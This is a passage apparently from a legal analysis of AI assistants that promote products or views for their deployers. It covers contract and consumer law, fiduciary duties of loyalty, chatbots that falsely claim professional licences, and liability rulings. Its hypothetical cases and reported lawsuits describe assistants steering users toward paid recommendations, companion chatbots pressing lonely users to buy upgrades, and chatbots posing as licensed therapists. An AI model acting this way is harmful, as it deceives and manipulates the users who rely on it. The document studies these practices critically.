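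Scholars disagree about how much contract law can contribute. Faraoni notes in *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* that the AI Act does not apply in England and asks whether contracts made under AI manipulation would be valid there. In *Contract Law and Persuasive Design*, Tjong Tjin Tai stresses that contract law mostly tolerates sales techniques and has little theory of when it should not. In *Undoing Undue Influence*, Boyle (2024) thinks the doctrine has become too subjective and would drop the requirement that the buyer be vulnerable. Lonely users would then not have to prove their vulnerability in court, but the companion's conduct would matter even more, and in case 5 that conduct is fairly mild.

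A more basic limitation of the doctrine is its remedy. Rescission would give the user a refund of a few hundred dollars, much less than a lawyer would charge, and damages usually require a separate claim. Users would struggle to sue as a group because trust and pressure differ from one conversation to the next. Delay can also defeat a claim, as it did in *Allcard v Skinner*, where the woman waited about six years after leaving the sisterhood. If a chatbot changes someone's opinions without selling them anything, as in case 3, there is no contract to cancel.

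A consumer authority applying the UCPD can order the deployer to stop the practice for every user. Figueroa wants legislators to go further and ban undisclosed promotion inside companion chats, arguing that the loss to each user may look trivial but the total effect is not. The ban would not clearly cover case 5, where the companion is open about selling a plan. Figueroa's broader principle would help more, because it firmly separates commercial from non-commercial conversation. The deployer could still offer the premium plan on an ordinary sales page, but the companion could not ask the user to buy it.

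## Professional advice and the duty of loyalty

Shop assistants may steer customers towards the most profitable washing machine without mentioning the profit, as long as they do not mislead anyone. A financial adviser who did the same with a pension fund could lose the right to practise. Professionals usually need a licence to give advice and must be as competent as an ordinary member of the profession. Many also owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in the client's interest and to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest.

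One reason for the stricter rules is that clients, such as people who hire a lawyer, often lack the expertise to judge the advice they get. Users of an AI assistant are often in the same position. A duty of loyalty would cover hidden payments without proof of pressure or significant harm. But the law mostly imposes this duty on particular occupations, and a general assistant does not clearly belong to any of them.

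### Investment advisers and brokers

The leading American case is *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). The firm published an investment newsletter with about 5,000 subscribers. Several times it bought shares, recommended them as a long-term investment, and sold its own holding within days, after the price had risen. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American securities markets, asked for a court order requiring the firm to disclose this practice. The lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to harm its clients or that they had lost money.

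In SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau (1963), the Supreme Court held that the SEC did not have to show that an investment adviser intended to injure clients or that clients were actually injured. It reasoned that Congress had passed the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 to expose conflicts that might lead an adviser, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that was not disinterested. The adviser therefore had to disclose a conflict even if the recommendations were sound. A duty triggered by the conflict itself would suit AI assistants well, because a deployer may not know whether a payment changed a particular answer.

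Investment advisers must now disclose their conflicts fully enough for clients to give informed consent. Brokers, who carry out trades and often earn commissions, follow the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, in effect since June 2020. When they recommend an investment to an ordinary customer, they must act in that customer's best interest and not put their own first. They can keep their commissions, but their firms must end sales contests that reward staff for selling particular securities within a limited time.

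EU law is stricter for financial advisers who call their advice independent. Under the 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments (MiFID II), they may not keep commissions from the companies whose funds they recommend. Other advisers may keep a commission only if they disclose it, it improves the service, and it does not stop them from acting in the client's best interest. A ban may work better than the labels in the book experiments, because an adviser who cannot keep the commission has much less reason to steer clients.

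### Doctors and lawyers

In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor removed a leukaemia patient's spleen and used the cells to develop a commercially valuable cell line. California's Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about research or financial interests that may affect their medical judgment. Federal law is stricter about referral payments, making it a crime, with some exceptions, to knowingly pay or take money for referring patients to treatment covered by a federal health programme.

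American lawyers generally need a client's informed written consent before they act despite a serious conflict of interest, and state ethics rules mostly forbid them from paying for recommendations. If the travel assistant in case 1 were a doctor and the hotel a clinic, a label disclosing the payment would not necessarily make it lawful.

### Automated investment advice

Financial firms still owe clients their usual duties when software gives the advice. SEC staff confirmed this in 2017 for robo-advisers, which choose and manage a portfolio based on a client's answers to a questionnaire. In 2022, three Charles Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over their robo-adviser. Schwab had advertised it as free of advisory fees but kept part of every portfolio in cash, which its bank lent out at a profit. According to the SEC, Schwab's own analysis showed that holding this cash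 would leave clients worse off in most market conditions.

The Schwab case resembles case 2, in which an assistant recommends its developer's own subscription. No outsider paid Schwab to steer clients, and they knew whose service they were using. But as an adviser, Schwab had to explain how it profited from the cash.

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a tougher rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive technology in their dealings with investors. Firms would have had to check whether the technology put their interests ahead of investors' and, if it did, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. The SEC thought that such technology could spread a conflict to many investors quickly and be too complex for disclosure to work. Industry critics complained that the definition of the technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet.

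The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with 13 others. The older duties remain, but companies outside the financial industry rarely consider themselves bound by them. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, warned investors in March 2025 that nobody authorises or supervises publicly available AI tools as financial advisers.

### When an assistant becomes an adviser

MiFID II defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about a transaction in financial instruments. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on the client's circumstances. A newspaper column on index funds does not qualify, because it addresses the general public. An AI assistant does what the definition describes when it asks for a user's age, income and plans and then names a fund.

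American law also distinguishes personal advice from general publishing. An investment adviser is anyone who advises others about securities as a business and for compensation, and SEC staff count payments from third parties as compensation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court excluded genuine newsletters that give all their readers the same advice. Justice Byron White, in a separate opinion, asked whether the speaker personally handles a client's affairs and exercises judgment in light of that client's needs. An AI assistant's answer about one user's savings is closer to such personal advice than to a newsletter.

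Another possible test is whether the assistant claims to be a professional, but a company can avoid the title. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without a licensed professional's involvement, but people still ask ChatGPT for such advice.

Reliance alone would be too broad a test. Most users do not check AI answers, according to the figure cited by the FTC, but many readers do not check encyclopedias either. Whether the assistant makes a personal recommendation seems the best test, because it depends on what the assistant does, which a disclaimer cannot easily change. Making such a recommendation would not by itself turn the travel assistant into a regulated adviser, since people generally need no professional licence to recommend a hotel.

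### Chatbots that claim to be licensed

American states have acted faster against false credentials than against conflicts of interest. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI developers and deployers from using titles or phrases that imply the advice comes from a licensed health professional. In 2025, Nevada prohibited companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care. Illinois banned AI therapy itself in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, although licensed therapists may still use AI for certain supporting tasks. The GUARD Act, a federal bill introduced in October 2025, would bar chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed therapists, doctors, lawyers or financial advisers.

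A company whose chatbot discloses that it is software could comply with most of these rules and still take money for the chatbot's recommendations. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots addresses this problem by allowing a chatbot to advertise a product in conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The company also may not use what people tell the chatbot to decide which advertisements to show them. An exception allows advertisements for the chatbot itself, so a mental health chatbot could probably promote a premium plan like the one in case 5.

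The lawsuits also focus on chatbots' claims to professional credentials. The complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* alleged that the company's chatbots posed as licensed psychotherapists. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the same company after an investigator found a character described as a doctor of psychiatry. According to the state, the character claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence. The state asked the court to stop the company's chatbots from practising medicine unlawfully.

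Two months earlier, the insurer Nippon Life had sued OpenAI in Chicago. It alleged that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping a woman who was trying to reopen a claim she had already settled. The case is a poor test of loyalty to users, because the user's opponent brought it.

A false claim of professional ability can also be ordinary deception. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The agency issued its final order in January 2025. Sayyed criticises much of the FTC's newer theory about hidden aims, but sees no difficulty in treating this kind of claim as deceptive, because the claim that software replaces a lawyer is express and can be false.

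### Professional speech after Chiles v. Salazar

Any American rule about advice given in words must now take account of the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. Some of her clients, including minors, want to reduce unwanted sexual attractions or change their behaviour. A 2019 Colorado law prohibited licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor's gender transition. The lower courts held that the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech incidentally, so Colorado had only to show that it was rational.

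The Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one on 31 March. It held that a state cannot turn Chiles's words into conduct by calling them treatment, and that the law permitted one view on a contested question while forbidding the other. The First Amendment almost never allows this, and it protects licensed professionals much as it protects everyone else. The decision has limits, because Chiles did not challenge the ban on physical treatments and the lower courts still have to apply the stricter test.

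The Court left several kinds of regulation intact. The Constitution does not fully protect fraud, so states can probably still penalise a company whose chatbot falsely claims to have a medical licence. Laws may also require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, so they should be able to require a deployer to disclose that a fund pays it. The Court also distinguished malpractice claims, because claimants must prove that a breach of duty injured them.

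Illinois's ban on AI therapy looks more vulnerable. A company could argue that its chatbot only talks, as Chiles does. Colorado conceded at the hearing that unlicensed life coaches could lawfully give the advice it had forbidden Chiles to give. Illinois could reply that its law regulates who may practise, not which views they may express, and the Court accepted that licensing laws have traditionally tested qualifications. Whether a company has speech rights in everything its chatbot writes also remains unsettled.

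Rules on professional titles may face challenges too. CIR, a public-interest law firm, is relying on the decision to challenge a Louisiana law that bars licensed counsellors from calling their work "psychological". A victory there would not necessarily protect a chatbot that invents a licence number, since the counsellors say they are describing their work truthfully.

Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision greatly weakens the professions' authority over advice. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, welcomes it as the end of a "labeling game" in which governments classify speech as conduct. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, feared that the decision could endanger rules that require counsellors to promote a client's best interests or forbid them to exert undue influence.

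Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, was less worried. Kagan wrote that laws regulating the content of advice without favouring a viewpoint raise a harder question, which the Court did not decide, and that Jackson's own list included quite a few such laws. A duty of loyalty would be such a law if it applied to every paid recommendation, whichever fund or hotel the assistant praised. It has a good chance of surviving, particularly if disclosure satisfies it.

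### The case for loyal assistants

The best-known argument for extending professional duties to technology companies comes from Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Balkin proposed that online companies that collect personal data should owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Applied to AI assistants, the argument runs as follows:

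1. Users tell an assistant a great deal about their needs, finances and worries.
2. They depend on its answers and cannot see how it produced them.
3. The deployer encourages this trust by presenting the assistant as being on the user's side.
4. The deployer can exploit the information and the trust for its own gain.
5. The law should impose a duty of loyalty on anyone in such a position, as it does on doctors and lawyers.
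6. The deployer should therefore owe its users loyalty.

Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a mapping service that sends a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant has paid, which is close to case 1. The first two premises hold for most people who plan a trip or discuss their savings with an assistant. Whether the third holds depends on the product. The fifth is the most disputed, because the law does not normally require loyalty from everyone who earns another person's trust.

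*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) supports the fifth premise by pointing out that the alternative, notice and consent, is weak. Consumer privacy law largely relies on it, but most users do not read the contracts they accept. Assistants such as Alexa and Siri may appear to act for their users while having conflicts of interest built into their design.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds that such an assistant is legally an agent of the company that deploys it, not of the user. It cites an example from OpenAI's February 2025 model specification in which a model declines to provide information about a competitor's product. Declining would be loyal to the deployer, but a human agent of the user who did the same would have a conflict of interest. Considerable money is at stake, since Amazon expected its shopping assistant Rufus to generate $10 billion in additional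 sales in a year.

A duty of loyalty does not require a new statute. *AI loyalty* (2020) suggests that consumer agencies could act against hidden conflicts, or that companies could promise loyalty in their terms of service. Courts could also imply a promise of loyalty into the contract, much as they imply that goods are fit for ordinary use even if the seller gives no warranty. This last idea is the most ambitious, because companies otherwise have little reason to promise more than their competitors do.

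*Chiles* complicates Balkin's proposal, which rests partly on the argument that governments can regulate speech within a relationship of trust more freely than they can regulate public debate. Supporters can no longer assume that calling a company a fiduciary weakens its right to speak. They would do better to base the duty of loyalty on the conflict of interest.

### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

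Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen made the most influential objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of an American company owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company's income comes from selling access to users' attention, loyalty to users would often cost shareholders money. Khan and Pozen compare such a company to a doctor whose main income comes from helping others market goods to patients. They argue that a duty to users would clash with this business model unless the duty were weak, in which case it would leave the model unchanged and make it look respectable.

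Balkin replies that directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, shareholders could not demand disloyalty, just as they cannot demand illegal pollution. Andrew Tuch, another law professor, points out that shareholder-owned financial companies already owe fiduciary duties to their clients. These replies answer the legal objection, and in the Schwab case a regulator enforced such a duty.

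But the Schwab case also supports Khan and Pozen's practical point. A company with a duty of loyalty may still look for ways to profit from the people it serves, so enforcing the duty depends on a regulator that can examine the company's software and finances.

Senator Brian Schatz's Data Care Act, introduced in 2018 and again in later years, would have imposed a duty of loyalty on online services that handle personal data. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act has a clause on agents that earn commissions, but it would not impose a duty of loyalty.

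### The European Law Institute's model rules

The European Law Institute (ELI), an association of scholars, judges and practitioners, has drafted model rules for "digital assistants" that help consumers make contracts. ELI's fellows adopted them on 15 April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules are not binding, but lawmakers can borrow from them. Christoph Busch, who commented favourably on the Digital Fairness Act's articles on agents, was one of the four scholars who led the project.

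The ELI distinguishes between two contracts. In the first, a supplier provides the assistant to the consumer. In the second, the consumer buys something from a business with the assistant's help. An assistant that favours certain sellers therefore creates a problem under the first contract, even if the seller in the second has behaved properly.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making*, published in December 2023, discusses the conflict that arises when an assistant built into a smart product or an online marketplace serves both the consumer and the company behind it. One solution would be for the supplier to explain clearly that the assistant considers only certain sellers and that others exist. The other would be to bar assistants from serving both sides, which would avoid the conflict but could make it harder for marketplaces and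 manufacturers to offer them.

The report also proposes that consumers be able to set the criteria an assistant uses. A trader would have to disclose any criteria that consumers cannot change, such as a fixed supplier of coffee pods, and explain which criteria take priority. A traveller would have to be told if a hotel's commission raised its ranking. The European Law Institute argues that it is less reasonable to hold consumers responsible for their assistant's purchases if they could not know or set the criteria, and the supplier might then have to cover their losses.

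In the final rules, Article 12 covers conflicts of interest, and Article 15 requires the supplier to warn users about problematic trading partners it becomes aware of. Article 6 lets consumers confirm or object to contracts. Under Article 22, consumers are not always bound when an assistant departs from what they could reasonably expect. In the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that some provisions might be too rigid and hold back innovation. Sophia Tang, a law professor in Wuhan, worried about fairness to sellers when an assistant behaves unpredictably.

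Tang also questioned whether the rules treat assistants as tools, as the ELI intends, because they borrow several features from agency law. For hidden advocacy, it matters little whether an assistant is classed as a tool or an agent, as long as the supplier is responsible for the conflict of interest. The ELI is now preparing standard contract terms with UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, in a project due to run until March 2027.

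### A savings question and the test cases

Suppose a 45-year-old asks a general assistant where to invest $20,000 for 20 years. The assistant asks about the user's income and plans, then recommends a fund that costs 1.2% a year and pays the deployer a commission. A similar fund costs 0.2% a year. If both earn 6% a year before costs, the user would end up with about $51,100 in the recommended fund and $61,800 in the cheaper one, a difference of roughly $10,700.

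The deployer was paid for making a personal recommendation about a security, so in the United States it is probably acting as an investment adviser, whatever it calls itself. It would have to disclose the commission and obtain informed consent. If it earned money on each sale, it might also need to register as a broker. In the EU it would probably need authorisation to give investment advice. It could not keep the commission if it called the advice independent, and it would struggle to show that the payment improved the service.

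The hotel recommendation in case 1 works the same way, but the traveller has much less protection because travel advice is not regulated like investment advice. The best American argument for a stronger duty comes from the law on travel agents. In *McCollum v. Friendly Hills Travel Center* (1985), a California appeals court treated a travel agent who arranges a holiday as the traveller's agent for that transaction, with a duty to disclose material information. An assistant that plans and books the whole trip could fit this description, but one that only lists hotels probably could not, particularly if a court agrees that it is the deployer's agent.

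A duty of loyalty would make the most difference in case 2, because the developer could no longer rely on the fact that users expect it to promote its own subscription. If the duty required only disclosure, the developer could satisfy it by disclosing its own interest in one sentence. A best-interest standard like the one for brokers would require the developer to consider the free spreadsheet too. No such standard applies to software for household receipts.

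In case 3, the developer gains no money from the argument against beef, so a duty limited to financial conflicts would not apply. A broader duty could require the assistant to pursue the user's goals instead of the developer's. Chiles similarly describes her own counselling as starting from what clients want, not from goals she has set in advance. But American lawmakers would have to write the duty neutrally. A rule against discouraging people from eating meat would single out one view, whereas a rule against secretly replacing a user's goals would apply equally to an assistant that promotes beef.

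## Who is liable when the assistant's advocacy causes loss

A company can break an advertising rule without owing any user money. To get compensation, a user has to show that the company is legally responsible for what its assistant wrote, that it was at fault in whatever sense the law requires, and that the law compensates the kind of loss the user suffered. Courts have mostly held companies responsible for their chatbots' words. Proving a loss that the law compensates is often harder, because advocacy usually costs people small amounts of money and injures nobody.

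### Whose statement it is

In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, even after the trip. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it was not liable for what a chatbot had told a customer.

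In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case in British Columbia, the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot said. It also found that customers do not have to check one part of the site against another.

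*Moffatt* binds no other court, and neither side had a lawyer. Hedley (2024), in a message to fellow legal scholars, thought its analysis rather superficial. But higher courts are reaching similar results. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, decided a case about a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had wrongly described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic surgery and offered to book an appointment. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that the texts supplied to it contained no such claim.

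The court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own commercial practice. The clinic had enough control over the chatbot, which it showed after the complaint by adding an instruction and a word filter that stopped the false answers. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the ruling as consistent with *Moffatt*. The ruling is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

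On 28 May 2026 a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), held Google directly responsible for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, even though a search engine mainly points to other people's pages. One summary had wrongly associated two publishers with subscription traps after confusing them with other companies. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the court relied on the summary's own wording and structure, and above all on claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the links, because the summary made sense without them. The ruling is provisional, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

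In September, a court in Aachen applied the same reasoning to Google's AI Mode, which had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, notes that the doctor had alerted Google twice and that Google had refused to act. The court also said that Google could have discovered the error by asking its own AI about the doctor's objections.

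A Berlin court took the opposite view four days after the Munich ruling. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained that a search engine's AI answers listed cheap imitations of its brands. The court held that the answers were not the operator's own commercial communication, because users understand them as a new format for search results. The Munich summary had invented a connection, whereas the Berlin answers reported comparisons from other sites. The Berlin case also differed in that the perfume company relied on trade mark and competition law.

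Of these rulings, the Berlin judgment is the most informative about advocacy. The court stressed that the operator received no payment for naming the imitations and that nobody had shown that it favoured its advertisers. It also said that users would be disappointed if a search engine gave priority to its business partners. The travel site in case 1 gives a business partner priority by selling its recommendation to a hotel chain, so it would struggle to deny responsibility for the answer even on the Berlin court's reasoning.

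### Developer, deployer and advertiser

The deployer is the easiest party to hold liable because its name is on the product. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) summarises an essay in which the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that would be liable for a human writer's mistakes should also be liable for the same mistakes made by its software.

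The advertiser may also be liable if it knew that the recommendation would carry no label. A hotel chain that paid for an unlabelled recommendation in the assistant's ordinary voice could hardly claim that it expected users to recognise it as an advertisement. If the chain had bought a labelled placement and the deployer left out the label to get more bookings, the chain would have a good defence.

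A developer that only supplied the model is less directly involved in the sale, but it becomes a more plausible defendant if it trained the preference into the model or learned how the deployer was using it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let the claims against Google proceed alongside those against Character Technologies, partly because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google supplied a component of the product.

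Companies also divide the cost by contract. A developer may cap what it owes the deployer, and the deployer may require the hotel chain to reimburse any compensation it pays. These terms normally bind only the companies that signed them, so the traveller can still sue the deployer for the full loss. If the developer's cap is €10,000 and its model causes €100,000 in claims, the deployer bears the other €90,000.

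Some contracts put the loss on the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent. EU law lets courts strike out unfair terms in consumer contracts and prevents companies from contracting out of liability for defective products that injure someone. Air Canada also tried to rely on its terms, but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

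### What fault a buyer must prove

The required fault depends on the type of claim.

| Claim | Fault | Money lost on a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Knowing or reckless deception | Covered |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Lack of reasonable care | Often covered, with limits on who owes the duty |
| Strict product liability | None, but the product must be defective | Usually not covered |
| Consumer statute | Often none beyond a misleading practice | Usually covered if the practice caused it |

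*Moffatt* was a claim for negligent misrepresentation. The customer had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement caused a loss. The duty came from the relationship between a business and its customer. American law is often narrower. The Restatement (Second) of Torts describes a duty to people who use the information in business transactions, and some states impose this duty only on companies whose business is supplying information.

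A warning that the AI makes mistakes can defeat such a claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation suit over an invented accusation of embezzlement, partly because ChatGPT had warned the reader about errors and the reader had not believed the accusation. The Hamm court viewed such warnings differently. It found no general rule that consumers distrust chatbots, and thought that many trust a machine more than a person. In any case, a warning about errors does not excuse a hidden payment, because the user expects honest mistakes, not advice that someone has paid to influence.

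Consumer statutes suit advocacy better because liability depends on the practice and its effect. Under New York's ban on deceptive acts, for example, the buyer doesn't have to prove intent or reliance on a particular statement, although the deception must have caused the loss. Since 2022 the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has required member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation, but national law sets the conditions, and in Germany the consumer must prove at least negligence.

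### Judging a system without intentions

*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by law professors Jack Balkin and Ian Ayres, addresses a problem with the many legal rules that depend on what someone meant to do. Today's AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, so a company could escape such a rule by replacing an employee with a program.

Ayres and Balkin would judge the program's conduct by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. The law already applies such standards to people. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, and they often presume that people intend the foreseeable results of their acts. Under this approach, a deployer whose companion chatbot presses a lonely user to upgrade could not defend itself by saying that the program meant no harm.

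Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

One objection is that some rules have good reason to require a guilty state of mind. Under the First Amendment, a public figure suing for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and a court cannot replace this with a test of reasonable care. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false statements by its AI tools. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses his theory for proving that state of mind, which relies on output in which a chatbot allegedly incriminated its maker. Such output is weak evidence because the model could have made that up too.

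Another objection is that strict standards may make assistants less useful. TCI Law points out that the safest way for an AI to comply with the Munich ruling would be to never say anything negative about anyone, which would make it useless to a person asking whether an email is a scam. This objection is weaker for paid steering, because a deployer can avoid liability by disclosing the payment or refusing it.

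The main objection to applying an objective test to advocacy is that courts have no agreed benchmark for it. They have long experience of what a careful driver does, but not of how often a fair assistant should name each brand of shoe. Judges would have to build a benchmark from product ratings, the user's request and what other developers do.

### What a careful developer would have tested

In Case 4, the assistant has an unintended preference for one brand of running shoe. The developer would be negligent only if a careful developer would have found the preference or, after learning of it, corrected it.

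Testing for such a preference is not difficult. A developer can ask for shoes in several hundred phrasings and compare how often the model recommends each brand with that brand's independent ratings. It can also swap the brand names on two otherwise identical descriptions. If the model's choice follows the name, it has a preference for that brand. Wu and colleagues ran comparable tests from outside the companies, so cost is a poor excuse for a large developer. A careful developer would start with loans, insurance and medicines, where a bad recommendation can do the most damage, and repeat the tests after each major update.

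American courts sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the expected harm, a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Suppose the tests and the correction cost $50,000, and that without them 100,000 buyers would each pay $10 too much. The precaution would prevent $1 million of losses, so leaving it out looks careless. But in case 4 the shoes are equally good. If they also cost the same, the buyers lose nothing, so the developer may have been careless without owing anyone compensation.

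Rival manufacturers do lose sales. The perfume company in Berlin was in a similar position, but the court dismissed its competition claim, partly because the search engine earned nothing from the imitations and increased their sales only incidentally. The developer's position weakens once the researcher reports the preference, as Google's did in Aachen after the doctor's complaints. But a preference for a good shoe is not a false statement of fact, and the report alone would not create a claim.

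### Why a bad purchase is often not enough

"Pure economic loss" is money lost without injury to a person or damage to property, such as paying too much for a hotel. Courts limit claims for such losses because one careless statement can cost many people money, and because contracts usually deal with price and quality. English law made an important exception in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), which allows claims against people who take responsibility for advice that others rely on. The claimant still lost, because the bank that gave the advice had disclaimed responsibility.

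Product liability does not require proof of fault, but it covers fewer kinds of loss. In the EU, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products marketed after 9 December 2026 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's model under its own brand can also count as a manufacturer.

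The new Directive compensates for:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes.

The directive also removes the old €500 threshold for property damage, as *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains. But under its recitals, pure economic loss should not by itself lead to liability. The directive therefore doesn't cover the overpriced hotel in case 1, the unnecessary subscription in case 2 or the cost of the companion's premium plan in case 5. The user in case 5 could have a claim for a recognised psychiatric illness if the companion's conduct caused it. There could likewise be liability for the injury if a model promoted a food supplement that reacted badly with a common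 medicine.

Even after an injury, the company might argue that it supplied information, not a defective product. In *Krone* (C-65/20, 2021), a newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new Directive's recitals also exclude information as such. A claimant would answer that a newspaper carries advice that people write, whereas the function of an assistant's software is to produce the advice. That seems the better argument, but the Court has not yet ruled on it.

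The Directive helps claimants who can show a covered injury. Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. Under Article 10, the court can presume a defect if the company fails to comply. It can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant's account is likely. These rules would be well suited to exposing hidden instructions, but they do not apply to claims for purely financial loss.

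The new rules will also not be in place everywhere on time. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent its implementing bill to parliament. An assistant launched before the deadline stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have filled part of the gap. It covered fault-based claims for any loss that national law compensates, and would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. This would have helped the traveller in Lisbon show that the payment led to the answer, but the traveller would still have had to prove that the answer led to the booking. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

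The debate has since resumed. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for new rules. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers are split.

### Section 230 and generated text

American companies have a defence without a close European equivalent. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This protects a forum when a user posts a libel, but not anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the content.

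Section 230 immunity is a poor fit for a chatbot's answer, because the user supplies only a question and the company's model writes the reply. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI output that goes beyond selecting or digesting existing content would not be protected. The Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230. Character Technologies did not rely on the immunity when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the *Garcia* suit.

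The defence is stronger when an assistant quotes a seller's page word for word. A deployer might also argue that the text came from the model's developer. This argument is weak in case 1, where the deployer told the model to favour the hotel. It would be stronger in case 4 if the deployer had merely passed on the model's answer without knowing about the model's preference.

Payment makes immunity less likely. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a federal appeals court denied immunity to an advertising network whose affiliates promoted weight-loss products on fake news sites, because the network had helped develop the deceptive content. The traveller's complaint in case 1 is also mainly that the deployer did not disclose its own contract with the hotel, which is not information from a third party.

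### Output as protected speech

Companies also argue that the First Amendment protects their models' output. Character Technologies did so in *Garcia*, relying on its users' right to receive speech. Judge Conway accepted that the company could invoke that right, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as expression.

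She also allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its conversations. American courts have long made this distinction. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that strict product liability did not cover the ideas in the book. Under *Garcia*, a companion that pressures users to stay could be a badly designed product, but a one-off remark in favour of a hotel looks more like the ideas in a book.

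*Garcia* settled before any appeal, so the ruling is only one trial judge's preliminary view. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end Starbuck's defamation suit at an early stage. Starbuck must still prove his claims.

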